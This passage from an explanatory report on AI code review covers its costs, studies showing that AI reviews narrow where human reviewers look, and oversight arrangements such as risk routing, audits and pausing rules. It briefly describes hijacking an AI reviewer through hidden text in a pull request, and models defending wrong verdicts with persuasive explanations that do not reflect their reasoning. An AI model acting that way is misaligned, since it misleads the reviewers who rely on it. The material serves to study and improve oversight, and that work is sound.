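At the upper end of the price range, the cost of AI review matters. Suppose a company has 100 developers who each open five pull requests a week, and it pays $20 for each review. It would spend $10,000 a week, or $100 per developer. If developer time costs $100 an hour, AI review would have to save each developer an hour a week to break even on time alone. The median respondent in the Microsoft survey spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review, so saving one hour is plausible. If the tool reviews each pull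 request again after each of two rounds of fixes, it would have to save three hours.

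## What AI review does to the human reviewer

Yang and colleagues estimated that a person and Claude Opus 5 would together catch 82.1 percent of the bugs in their benchmark, assuming that the person would review just as carefully after seeing the AI's findings. The best evidence on that assumption comes from a 2024 experiment, in which developers who started from an AI review mostly commented on the places it had flagged and found no more serious problems than developers who worked alone.

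### An experiment with 29 developers

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 professional developers and one former professional, with a median of ten years' programming experience. Each reviewed up to three Java or Python programs of at most 528 lines, such as a stopwatch, a maze generator and tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 problems across twelve versions (six programs, each in both languages). About 30 percent were functional faults such as wrong logic, and the rest made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it.

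Participants reviewed each program under a different condition. In one, they had no AI review. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which used GPT-4 and had received the program with a one-line request for a detailed review. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that covered every planted problem, to imitate a future AI reviewer that misses nothing important. The researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT reword it, and told participants that software had produced it. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition.

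| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed in the review participants received | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems listed in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

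Participants revised ChatGPT's review, on average keeping 7.1 of its 8.8 points and adding 4.7 problems of their own. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and judged the other problems ChatGPT raised less severe than the planted ones, with averages of 1.6 and 2.2. ChatGPT missed a planted bug that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. One of its low-rated comments called a method's logic sound and suggested adding comments to explain it.

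ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average. If developers had found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have ended with about 71 percent, but they ended with 50 percent. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review drew attention away from the rest of the code. Another possibility is that ChatGPT mostly found problems the developers would have found anyway, so they had less to add by reading carefully.

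The location of the comments supports the first explanation. Participants commented on 484 different lines without AI, compared with 371 when they started from ChatGPT's reviews. Some of that gap arises because people who receive the same comments and keep most of them will mark the same lines. In one program, however, three reviewers without AI reported eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's review reported three such problems. Two colleagues who start from the same AI review may therefore be less likely to catch what the other misses.

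The AI reviews also saved no time. The average times in the table are longer with AI, but the differences aren't statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings because of measurement errors. Even the complete review didn't make participants faster, presumably because they couldn't know it was complete and still had to check each comment against the code.

Reviewers found no more of the planted problems with ChatGPT's help than without it, but with so few reviews, this result is imprecise. The published estimate and its standard error are consistent with anything from about half to about double the odds of finding a planted problem. A reviewer who finds 50 percent of them alone might find anywhere from 33 to 66 percent with ChatGPT's review. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be too small and ask other researchers to repeat the experiment.

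The model, GPT-4, is also long out of date. It was given only the program in its prompt, while the agents in Yang and colleagues' benchmark could explore the whole repository, and the best of them found 71.9 percent of the bugs. If an AI reviewer finds 70 percent of the serious problems and the person keeps them all, the final review will include more of them than a review by someone who finds 50 percent alone, even if the person adds nothing. So the result on serious problems probably no longer holds for the best AI reviewers on public code.

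The effect on attention may well persist, because participants who received the complete review also tended to focus on the lines it mentioned. No newer experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited this experiment as the controlled evidence, and Rahman and colleagues called for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' judgment, fatigue and skills.

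### How an AI review can mislead

Reviewers' attention is uneven even without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. Directing that attention can help. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested 85 developers to see whether comments from earlier human reviewers influenced later reviewers. About 70 percent of the participants were prone to availability bias, the tendency to overweight whatever comes to mind easily. Yet according to Tufano and colleagues' summary, the existing comments helped reviewers find some kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

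The effect therefore depends on which parts of the code the AI comments on. An AI reviewer might comment on the misleading variable name in the online shop's pull request and the number 50 in the middle of the function. A colleague who checks both comments may feel that the review is done and never open the refund file.

Older models often flagged different problems than human reviewers did. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's reviews of 240 pull requests with 739 comments in which people had suggested changes to the same code. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as people did but raised only 10 percent of the problems they had raised. Human comments are an imperfect standard, and newer models would probably do better. Still, a reviewer who checked ChatGPT-4's suggestions would have had less time to look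 for the problems that people raised.

An AI system can also mislead reviewers before they open the code. Kamalı and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that links a small user interface change to an unrelated task. If the change's author accepts the link without checking it, the next agent bases its summary on the wrong task, and a third assigns a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

An AI review that reports no problems may also lead human reviewers to assume there are none. One developer in the Beko study by Cihan and colleagues worried that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

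A clean report from the AI reviewer is a reason to worry less, but how much less depends on its detection rate. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain a serious bug, and the AI reviewer catches 7 of those bugs without raising any false alarms. The other 93 changes get a clean report, and only 3 of them contain a serious bug. The table compares the results when a colleague reads every change with the results when the colleague relies entirely on the AI reviewer. It assumes that the colleague finds half of all serious bugs when reading carefully, and that the colleague and the AI reviewer miss bugs independently.

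| AI reviewer catches | Bugs missed by the colleague alone | Bugs missed if the colleague trusts the AI | Bugs missed if both review carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 of 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |

A team that relies too much on the weaker AI reviewer does worse than it would with no AI. With the stronger one, the team still gains, but it misses twice as many bugs as it would if the colleague kept reading. The bugs left after a clean report are also likely to be hard for AI reviewers to find, such as those that aren't visible in the diff.

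In a survey of Microsoft developers by Newman and colleagues, 54 percent of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Forty-six percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Neither figure measures how many bugs got through. Reviewers who notice that the AI missed something may have kept reading after checking its comments, and conscientious reviewers may worry most. Still, respondents reported helpful strategies for every other main difficulty with AI review, such as inaccurate or wordy comments, but none for over-reliance.

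A wrong comment can do direct damage if the author acts on it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that some AI comments sounded reasonable but were nonsense, and that people follow them and introduce problems. Suppose the shop's author has corrected the condition to "50 or more". An AI reviewer that misreads the rule might recommend "more than 50" and confidently explain how such thresholds normally work. An author in a hurry could accept the suggestion and bring the bug back.

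*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could judge if code met its requirements and found that more elaborate prompts can make them criticize correct code more often. These prompts can also lead models to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached it. A team that asks for detailed reasons in the hope of making comments easier to check may get wrong comments that are harder to dismiss.

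For *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue took 15 tasks in which a model's code had already passed every test, ran an AI review on the code, and had other models respond to the comments. Some of the changes broke working code, and Imbue calls these regressions "rare but real". The review helped on other tasks. One program had passed 22 of 23 tests, and Imbue tried four ways of acting on the review, with different models and review formats. All four got the program to pass the last test. Models made all the changes, so the results don't show how often a human author would follow a bad comment. An author who knows the code might reject such a comment, but one who had an agent write the code may be no better able to judge the comment than the models were.

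### An AI review up front or on request

One way to avoid steering the reviewer is to have the AI wait for questions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with one where the AI comments unprompted, in a study at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that develops software for connected cars. The paper cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as one reason for testing an assistant that initially offers no comments.

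Ten developers each reviewed the same two pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. On one pull request, the assistant provided a summary and a list of possible problems before the developer began, while on the other it only answered questions. The researchers varied which version of the assistant was used on which pull request. The assistant could search the diff, the rest of the code and the ticket explaining why the team wanted the change. Four developers belonged to the team that owned the code, and six came from other teams.

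Most developers preferred to get the AI's review up front, especially for a large pull request or unfamiliar code. Several thought it would help people who had just joined a team. One would also use it for small, low-risk changes and let the AI do most of the reviewing. The on-request version appealed more to developers who already knew the code or wanted to keep full control of the review. Some wanted both, depending on the situation.

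One developer who found the overview useful for large pull requests also felt "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and thought this might lead to missing something else. In an earlier interview, another developer said that people flooded with false alarms also "miss the real issues because you start ignoring the feedback".

The researchers observed and interviewed developers but didn't measure how many bugs they found or how long they took, so the study can't show which version leads to better reviews. The sample was also small, at ten people and two pull requests, and the assistant ran in a separate chat window that some participants found slow.

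Developers most wanted the overview for code they didn't know, where they are also least able to tell what it has left out. Someone who knows the shop's delivery code might notice that an overview omits refunds, while a newcomer probably wouldn't. But the newcomer might do worse without one. One participant expected the biggest benefit for colleagues who usually just skim a change and say it looks good.

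### Effects of AI review and of AI-written code

AI reviewers and coding agents spread through companies at about the same time, so their effects can easily be confused. Newman and colleagues asked about them in different parts of their survey. They asked about missed issues and over-reliance in relation to AI review. Their questions about fatigue, mentoring and the reviewer's role, which 322 people answered, covered what has changed since AI-assisted coding began.

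| Response | Yes | No | What the question was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues at least half the time | 54% | 46% | AI review |
| I worried at least half the time that my review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% | 54% | AI review |
| My reviewing has shifted to concerns such as design and intent | 71% | 14% | Change since AI-assisted coding |
| Reviews feel less like mentoring opportunities | 62% | 19% | Change since AI-assisted coding |
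| Reviewing drains me more | 56% | 24% | Change since AI-assisted coding |
| I have less patience and focus for reviewing | 53% | 19% | Change since AI-assisted coding |

(In the last four rows, the remaining respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.)

The shift toward design and intent probably has two causes. Some interviewees said that AI review removes small errors and lets them think about larger ones. Others have too much code to read closely and must choose what to focus on. Both groups would agree with the statement in the survey, although only the first has gained time for better reviews.

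The loss of mentoring seems to come largely from AI-written code. When a reviewer explains a mistake and the author passes the explanation to a coding agent, the author may learn nothing. One interviewee no longer felt like a mentor to other engineers, but like "a pass through back to these LLMs". AI review could also contribute. Zhong and colleagues found that AI reviewers share little knowledge about a project, and if an AI reviewer deals with a junior developer's mistakes before a colleague sees them, the colleague has fewer chances to teach. The junior developer may still learn from the AI's comments, and the survey doesn't separate these effects.

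Fatigue is harder to attribute to AI review. Interviewees mostly linked it to the number and size of pull requests, and one said that "a switch flipped" and they no longer had the patience to read line by line. Checking AI comments adds work, but far more survey respondents thought AI had sped up their reviewing than thought it had slowed it down.

Thirty-one percent of respondents said that authors took their comments less personally than before, and 12 percent disagreed. One possible reason is that some authors feel less attached to code that an agent wrote. Another is that reviewers can present a criticism as the AI's. This may spare feelings, but it fits poorly with the argument that people take more care when they are accountable to each other.

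The most detailed long-term evidence on human reviewers concerns AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests by coding agents. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their experience, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The pull requests hadn't become smaller. Approval rates for human-written changes fell in the same repositories, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

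The researchers interpret this as habituation, meaning that people approve agents' work more automatically as they get used to it. That is plausible, but reviewers might also learn which tasks an agent does well and assign it more of them. The size of a pull request is too crude a measure of difficulty to rule this out. Reviewers who had bad experiences with agents may also have stopped using them, leaving the more satisfied ones in the later data.

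Other studies suggest that people put *more* effort into reviewing AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, found that participants gave code labelled as the work of a language model the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. In open-source projects, Zhong and colleagues counted 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion when people reviewed AI-generated code than when they reviewed human-written code. These results don't necessarily contradict the habituation study, because habituation develops over many reviews, while a laboratory experiment captures a short period in which participants know that researchers are watching.

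### A causal account from 3,100 opinions

Agarwal and colleagues studied how these effects might fit together by analysing what software developers write publicly about code review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, kept the relevant ones from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Language models labelled the claims in each document, and the researchers used these labels to build a causal map by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

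The map records developers' opinions about what causes what, and Agarwal and colleagues describe it as a proposed theory that still needs testing. They also caution that public writing overrepresents vocal early adopters, includes promotion by companies that sell AI tools, and may be partly AI-generated. The map is most useful for separating explanations that people often treat as one.

Most of the effects depend on the reviewer's skill and on what the researchers call *review depth*, the attention a person gives to a change. Coding agents reduce depth by producing more code than people can read. Their code also tends to look polished, which can make a reviewer less careful. As one developer put it, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones". Suspicion increases depth. Another developer treats an agent like a very confident but only moderately competent junior colleague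 and reads every line.

AI review makes people more effective reviewers when it assists them by handling routine checks or explaining unfamiliar code. But when it replaces them, fewer people understand the code, feel responsible for it or pass on what they know. Developers disagree about whether fully automated review makes software better and more secure, and the research leaves that question open.

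Several of these effects form feedback loops. A reviewer who skims a change doesn't learn how it works. Agarwal and colleagues call this lack of understanding comprehension debt. It makes the next change to the same code harder to review, so the reviewer is more likely to skim that too. At the online shop, a colleague who approved three delivery changes because the AI reviewer found nothing wrong would be less likely to notice that the fourth breaks refunds. In a slower loop, people who write less code and get shallower feedback on it may become worse at reviewing.

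The map also gives a reason to question the move toward reviewing for design and intent. In this account, a reviewer who concentrates on the purpose of a change can build up comprehension debt even while paying close attention, because nobody has read the individual lines. Newman and colleagues' survey gives that idea little support so far, as respondents were almost evenly divided on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the codebase.

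Researchers could test understanding directly, rather than asking developers about it, by having some developers review a change with an AI review and others without one, then asking all of them to fix a bug in the same code a week later. The result would matter most for developers who are new to code review. Only 8 percent of respondents in the Microsoft survey had never reviewed code before AI-assisted coding began, so the survey provides little evidence about whether developers who learn to review alongside AI come to know their code as well as earlier developers did.

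## Oversight arrangements and the evidence for each

Most advice on overseeing AI review rests on what developers say has helped them. The largest set of such opinions comes from the Microsoft survey by Newman and colleagues. They asked 1,203 developers which of 14 strategies for using AI review they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. They used 942 of the answers to estimate how likely each strategy was to rank first.

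| Strategy | Used or seen by | Chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| Authors run AI review before asking a person | 69% | 29% |
| Several passes or several agents on one pull request | 55% | 20% |
| Team expectations in reusable instructions | 55% | 11% |
| Access to more code and supporting information | 46% | 11% |
| Better documentation of the codebase | 48% | 8% |
| A few specific concerns instead of a general review | 47% | 6% |

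The other eight scored 3 percent or less. A separate group of 635 developers picked the two most helpful of 14 strategies that don't depend on AI review, such as limiting the size of changes. Newman and colleagues caution that developers finding a strategy helpful doesn't show that it works. Developers can tell when the pull requests they receive have improved, but they can't see the bugs that everyone missed.

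### AI review by the author first

Under the top-ranked strategy, authors run an AI reviewer on their own change and address its findings before asking a colleague to review it. This is meant to keep avoidable mistakes from taking up the colleague's attention and to make authors look at code that an agent wrote. Expecting authors to review their own changes, with or without AI, also ranked first in the second list, where 27 percent put it in their top two. Newman and colleagues recommend that companies require authors to review their changes with AI. One manager they interviewed already requires this, and runs the AI again after submission to check whether the author skipped the review.

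Bakker (2026) argues in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* that a bot that reviews only after submission adds delay and makes authors return to work they had put aside. That is plausible, but neither Bakker nor the survey measured the effect on bugs or hours. At Beko, pull requests stayed open longer after the company introduced an AI reviewer. Running the reviewer earlier would move some of the review work to before the pull request opens, so the closing time would not include it. An author who hands every finding to a coding agent may also submit cleaner code without understanding it better.

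### Extra passes compared with a better prompt

Using several passes or agents, developers' second choice, is one of the few strategies that researchers have tested. Yang and colleagues tried five such set-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public half-and-half mix of bugs in CRBugBench. They also tried a single review with a broader prompt. The standard prompt tells the model to report only important findings. The broader one encourages it to explore further, report more and rank the results by severity, so that it is less likely to discard a real bug early.

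| Set-up | Known bugs in the top 5 findings | Gain in points | Cost, where one standard review is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard review | 57.3% | – | 1 |
| One review with the broader prompt | 62.6% | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 59.5% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 60.8% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
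| Five reviews by the same model, combined | 62.0% | 4.7 | 5.55 |
| A lead agent that delegates to sub-agents | 58.5% | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Extra passes help, as the developers said, but the broader prompt found slightly more bugs than five combined reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. Its largest gain, 5.8 points, came with Claude Opus 4.8, at 1.10 times the cost of a standard review. Developers had ranked extra passes above the broader prompt, giving changes to the wording or emphasis of instructions only a 3 percent chance of coming first. This may be partly because Microsoft gives its developers generous access to AI, so they have little reason to care what a pass costs.

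The broader prompt isn't a permanent answer either. With Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the test, it raised the number of findings per review from 6.3 to 10.0, while the share of bugs in the top five findings fell by just under a percentage point. A team using that model would have had more comments to read, with no benefit unless someone read past the fifth. With any model, some of the extra findings may also be false positives.

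### A person who filters the comments

In this arrangement, the AI drafts comments and a human reviewer decides which ones the code's author sees. This filtering is meant to spare authors wrong, trivial and wordy comments. Of the Microsoft developers who used AI for review, 46 percent posted its comments selectively and 39 percent edited them before posting them. One interviewee let a review agent run on its own until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and filters the results. Another described the embarrassment of having an agent "shotgun blast somebody's pull request" in their name.

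The RevMate trial at Mozilla and Ubisoft comes closest to measuring what happens when a reviewer filters AI comments before the code's author sees them. At Ubisoft, authors revised their code about as often after approved AI comments as after human ones. The trial had no group that received unfiltered comments, so it can't show how much filtering helped. A busy reviewer may also reject a correct warning because checking it takes too long. A team could reduce that risk by filtering only the minor findings and sending every severe one to the author.

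Filtering also takes time, because someone has to check every comment before posting it.

### The merge decision

Having a person decide whether to merge is supposed to catch what the AI misses and keep someone answerable for the result. Kamalı and colleagues include this in a five-stage process they propose, in which agents help prepare the pull request, choose reviewers, comment and collect lessons afterwards, while people decide at key points. They list over-reliance among the proposal's unsolved problems.

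Yang and colleagues recommend that an accountable person make the final decision on consequential changes, and that agents work unsupervised only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. Their results partly support the first recommendation, because Claude Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. But they tested bug detection rather than final approval, and a person who approves a change without reading it would not catch those bugs. For low-risk changes, the small Vercel comparison suggests that requiring human approval prevents few reverts.

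### Routing by risk

Routing gives each change as much review as its likely consequences justify. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests considering how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. The online shop's delivery-fee rule scores high on all three. A one-off script scores low, even if it is much longer.

This arrangement has the strongest experimental support, at least for risky changes. In the randomized trial at Meta by Paraspatki and colleagues, changes that got an expert reviewer and a warning were more likely to end up below the high-risk threshold. Developers could clear the warning with the expert's approval or a plan for switching the change off safely, or override it by giving a reason. A second trial, on more than 5,000 risky changes, tested a better way of choosing the expert. Recommended reviewers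 commented 9.94 percent more and accepted 7.77 percent more changes, with no significant slowdown. Neither trial showed that incidents fell.

Evidence for low-risk changes is weaker, because a system like RADAR selects changes that would probably have caused little trouble anyway. Yang and colleagues add that teams can save money by using a cheaper AI review for small, uniform changes. That makes sense when a person also reads the changes. If the AI's approval is enough to merge, the cheaper model would be the only reviewer, and a team might do better to use its best model.

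### Limits on change size

Some teams block pull requests above a certain size or make authors split them. Salesforce reports that large changes often got superficial reviews even before AI, and that AI now produces more code per task, spread across unrelated files. At Microsoft, 47 percent of respondents encountered overly large changes at least half the time, yet only 18 percent had used or seen a size limit, and 11 percent ranked it among their top two choices.

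In CRBugBench, agents missed more bugs in large changes, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether splitting a change helps. Splitting can also do harm. If the shop put the fee rule and the refund fix in separate pull requests and merged only the first, it would pay out wrong refunds until it merged the second. One Microsoft interviewee's team had several pull requests in progress that depended on each other, which made it impossible to know what merging any one of them would do.

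Another approach is to keep the pull request whole but show it to the reviewer in parts. Researchers at Lund University and the programming-tool company JetBrains developed this idea with 17 practitioners for *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*. The participants thought the biggest danger in reviewing AI-written code was not knowing which parts to trust, since an agent presents guesses and certainties in the same way. The resulting design is a three-level tool in which the reviewer starts with an overview, moves on to files marked by risk, and finishes with *chunks*, the smallest groups of edits that can be applied without breaking the build or the tests.

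In a survey of 43 practitioners, the three levels scored between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, with chunks highest. Sixty-three percent expected the tool to reduce their overall effort. The respondents were giving first impressions of an animated demonstration, and 35 percent of them had taken part in the earlier workshops. The researchers discarded another 54 responses as AI-generated. Chunks also wouldn't solve the shop's problem. If no test covers refunds on free deliveries, the fee rule builds and passes the tests by itself, so the tool would present it as independent of the refund code.

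### Written intent and disclosure of AI use

Authors can also explain why they made a change, so that reviewers don't have to work it out from the code. Agarwal and colleagues quote a developer who finds AI-written code harder to review because "you're reconstructing intent". In the Microsoft survey, 26 percent of respondents ranked more context on the author's intent and decisions in their top two, slightly fewer than chose self-review. Bakker wants authors to write the description by hand and ask specific questions, such as whether a new default value could fail in a case they missed. Such questions help a colleague focus, but they may also draw attention away from problems the author didn't think to ask about.

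There is some measured support from Meta. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a system that checks whether a coding agent did what its user wanted. It works in three steps:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from the developer's conversation with the agent and from linked documents, without seeing the code. "Added a 5-second timeout" would be a summary, while the purpose is to keep the program from freezing when another service doesn't respond.
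2. A second model describes what the code does, without seeing the author's summary.
3. A third compares the two and scores the gap from 0 to 100, counting unmet goals and risky additions that nobody requested.

The scores agreed closely with human ratings on 118 changes. When Meta introduced the tool, showing the scores reduced the gap by an additional 5.76 points. It is uncertain how many bugs this prevented, because the rollout wasn't randomized and the outcome was the same score that authors could see and try to improve. Maddila and colleagues attribute no defects to changes that authors reviewed themselves with the tool, but this covers only the period since its launch.

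The second step is worth copying because AI reviewers sometimes accept a description that the code contradicts. A reviewer that had to describe the shop's code before reading the pull request's text would write "more than 50", and the mismatch with "50 euros or more" would be easy to spot.

Disclosure of AI use has less support. Only 10 percent of respondents ranked information about how a change was made and how well its author understood it in their top two. One interviewee said that labelling a change as AI-written "totally changes how you look at the PR", since the change may not be needed at all. Others found labels useless or said it was hard to decide how much of a change counts as AI-written. Rahman and colleagues also describe this difficulty with mixed authorship, and they list as an open question which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written changes.

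### Repository knowledge in the AI's instructions

Teams can write down rules that their developers know but the code doesn't state, and give them to the AI reviewer. At the shop, one such rule would be that business customers always pay for delivery. These rules are meant to prevent missed bugs and mistaken objections caused by a lack of project knowledge. Developers in the Microsoft survey rated this practice fairly highly and Yang and colleagues recommend it, but neither study tested whether such instructions help agents find more bugs.

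Instructions take work to maintain. Twenty-six percent of respondents said supplying context took too much effort at least half the time, and 17 percent said AI review repeated a mistake after being told not to. One interviewee complained that agents apply recorded decisions more strictly than anyone intended. Newman and colleagues suggest paying a dedicated team to maintain this material.

Some teams give the agent that writes the code the same instructions as the reviewer. This keeps the two consistent, but if a rule is wrong or out of date, the agent will follow it and the reviewer will approve the result. Someone should therefore review changes to the instructions as carefully as changes to the code.

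### Restricted permissions for the AI reviewer

An AI reviewer has to read code and post comments, but it rarely needs passwords, customer data or permission to change the codebase. Withholding these limits the damage if someone hijacks the reviewer through hidden text in a pull request, or if it runs a harmful command by mistake. This is a standard argument in computer security, but none of the studies here measured how much harm such limits prevent in code review.

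Participants in the *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* workshops wanted a "security cage" that restricts the agent and shows the reviewer what the agent is allowed to do. This idea drew the most skepticism in the survey. Several respondents thought it redundant because teams normally set such limits when they configure the agent. Their objection was therefore to showing reviewers the limits, and it is weak evidence against having them.

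Tight limits on a review agent can make it miss bugs. In one CRBugBench task, on the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program and found that it could identify livestreams on only two of the nine pages tested. An agent that could only read the diff could not have gathered this evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent run code in a disposable copy of the repository, with no passwords and with internet access only to approved sites.

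### Over-reliance

The survey identified no helpful strategy for over-reliance because respondents had none to rank. Newman and colleagues drew their list from the interviews, and none of the 14 AI-review strategies addressed the problem. Some interviewees avoided agentic review because they feared losing their understanding of the code.

The most direct proposal is for people to review a change before they see the AI's findings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes someone think when they might otherwise just accept an answer. In other versions, the reviewer names the failure they expect before seeing the test results, or gives a reason based on evidence before accepting a high-risk change. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea in a controlled experiment with 199 people, but not on code review. *Engineering Reliable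 Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type something meaningless to get past the step, and that a lower acceptance rate could mean people are judging better or are just fed up.

Having reviewers read the code before they see the AI's comments fits the evidence on attention, since developers in the 2024 experiment mostly commented where the AI had. But it saves no reading time, and reviewers new to the code, who most need an overview, have to start without one. A team could show the AI's explanation of the change first and hold back its list of problems until the reviewer has commented, though an explanation can also steer the reviewer. Having the author of the change run the AI before review has a similar benefit, because the reviewer never sees the findings the author has already fixed.

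Yang and colleagues would also like AI reviewers to point out the parts they are least sure about. They say that training agents to do this well is a task for future research, so companies can't count on it yet.

A company can test the reading-first rule cheaply by hiding the AI's findings at first on a randomly chosen half of its medium-risk changes, then comparing how many confirmed bugs the human reviewers found by themselves in each half.

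### Monitoring the system

Published results come from other companies' code and from models that teams soon replace, so a company needs its own figures. The most useful figures come from a test set of past bugs. Yang and colleagues advise teams to build one from their own history, using the method behind CRBugBench. Someone should confirm that each bug came from the pull request blamed for it, and the test copy of the codebase must leave out all later history so that the agent can't look up the fix.

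The set should also include changes with no known problem, to measure false alarms. About 30 percent of Meta's benchmark consists of such changes, taken from the final versions of pull requests whose authors had fixed the problems reviewers found.

With 100 bugs and a detection rate of 70 percent, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Running the test once would cost about $300 at the price of an Opus 5 review in CRBugBench. The team should repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change, because a new model can miss bugs that the old one found. An upgrade can also raise costs. When Yang and colleagues replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in Claude Code, the average number of sub-agents per review rose from 0.1 to 9. If the team adds an instruction after each escaped bug, it should keep some recent bugs out of the instructions so that the test includes bugs the reviewer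 hasn't been told about.

*Dismissed comments* show where the model wastes developers' time, provided that developers record why they dismissed them. If a comment was wrong, the model may need better instructions. If it flagged something the author did on purpose, the team may be following a rule that nobody wrote down. Frequent dismissals alone don't justify switching off a whole category of comments, such as security warnings.

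For each *escaped bug*, the team should note whether the AI reported it, whether someone dismissed the report, and whether a person read the change, because the remedy depends on where the review failed. For example, a stronger model won't help if the AI reported the bug and the author ignored it.

Audits are necessary for changes that merge without human review, because otherwise nobody will notice a bug until it causes trouble. A person should review a random sample of these changes without first seeing the AI's verdict.

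A company should set rules in advance for pausing automatic approval, because they are easier to follow than rules managers have to invent while a release is waiting. Adams and colleagues report that Meta can suspend RADAR for any kind of change that triggers a safety incident.

### A worked policy for 200 pull requests a week

Suppose the online shop has 20 developers who submit 200 pull requests a week. All the numbers in this policy are illustrative.

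| Risk class | Pull requests | Typical changes | Who reviews | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | Help pages, added tests, log messages | AI approves; a person audits 9 at random, 20 minutes each | 3 |
| Medium | 80 | Ordinary features and bug fixes | One colleague, 30 minutes | 40 |
| High | 30 | Prices, refunds, logins, personal data, the AI's own instructions | Two colleagues, 45 minutes each | 45 |
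| Total | 200 | | | 88 |

A fixed list of files sets the minimum class for each change. The AI reviewer may raise a change's class but never lower it, so hidden text can't cause the reviewer to move a dangerous change into the low class. A change of more than 400 lines moves up one class unless the author can split it safely.

Every author states the purpose of the change in a sentence or two and runs the AI reviewer before submitting. For medium and high-risk changes, colleagues write their own comments before reading the AI's findings. The new delivery-fee rule is high-risk because it affects prices. Its author writes that private customers get free delivery from 50 euros and that business customers keep paying. One of its two reviewers must know the refund code. A typo fix on a help page merges as soon as the AI and the automated checks approve it.

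Reviewing would take each developer 4.4 hours a week on average. Dealing with the AI's findings would take authors another 37.5 hours across the team, assuming 5, 15 and 20 minutes for the three classes, and monitoring might take 4 more. The total is about 130 hours, or 6.5 per developer. If the AI reviews each pull request twice, once for the author and once before the merge, at $3 per review, it costs $1,200 a week.

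This policy takes more of the reviewers' time than having one colleague review everything, which took 77.5 hours if low-risk changes took 10 minutes each. Automatic approval saves only 12 hours after subtracting audit time, because the changes it covers were already quick to review, while the second reviewer on high-risk changes adds 22.5 hours. If only the riskiest 15 changes got a second reviewer, the total would be about the same as before, but reviewers would spend more of it on the changes that matter most.

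The audits can detect a serious failure but can't prove that automatic approval is safe. After 12 weeks, the team would have audited 108 of 1,080 low-risk changes. Even if it found no serious bugs in those, as many as 2.8 percent of all the changes, or about 30, could still contain one.

The rule for pausing automatic approval must also allow for small numbers. If developers normally revert 0.5 percent of low-risk changes, the team should expect about five reverts in 12 weeks, so a single revert in any given week is weak evidence of a problem. The policy therefore pauses automatic approval for one kind of change after any production incident or any serious bug found in an audit, and for the whole class after more than 10 reverts in 12 weeks. At the normal revert rate, that many would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Pausing the whole class would add 12 hours of reviewing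 a week, so the shop needs to keep that time available, or it will be tempted to ignore the rule.
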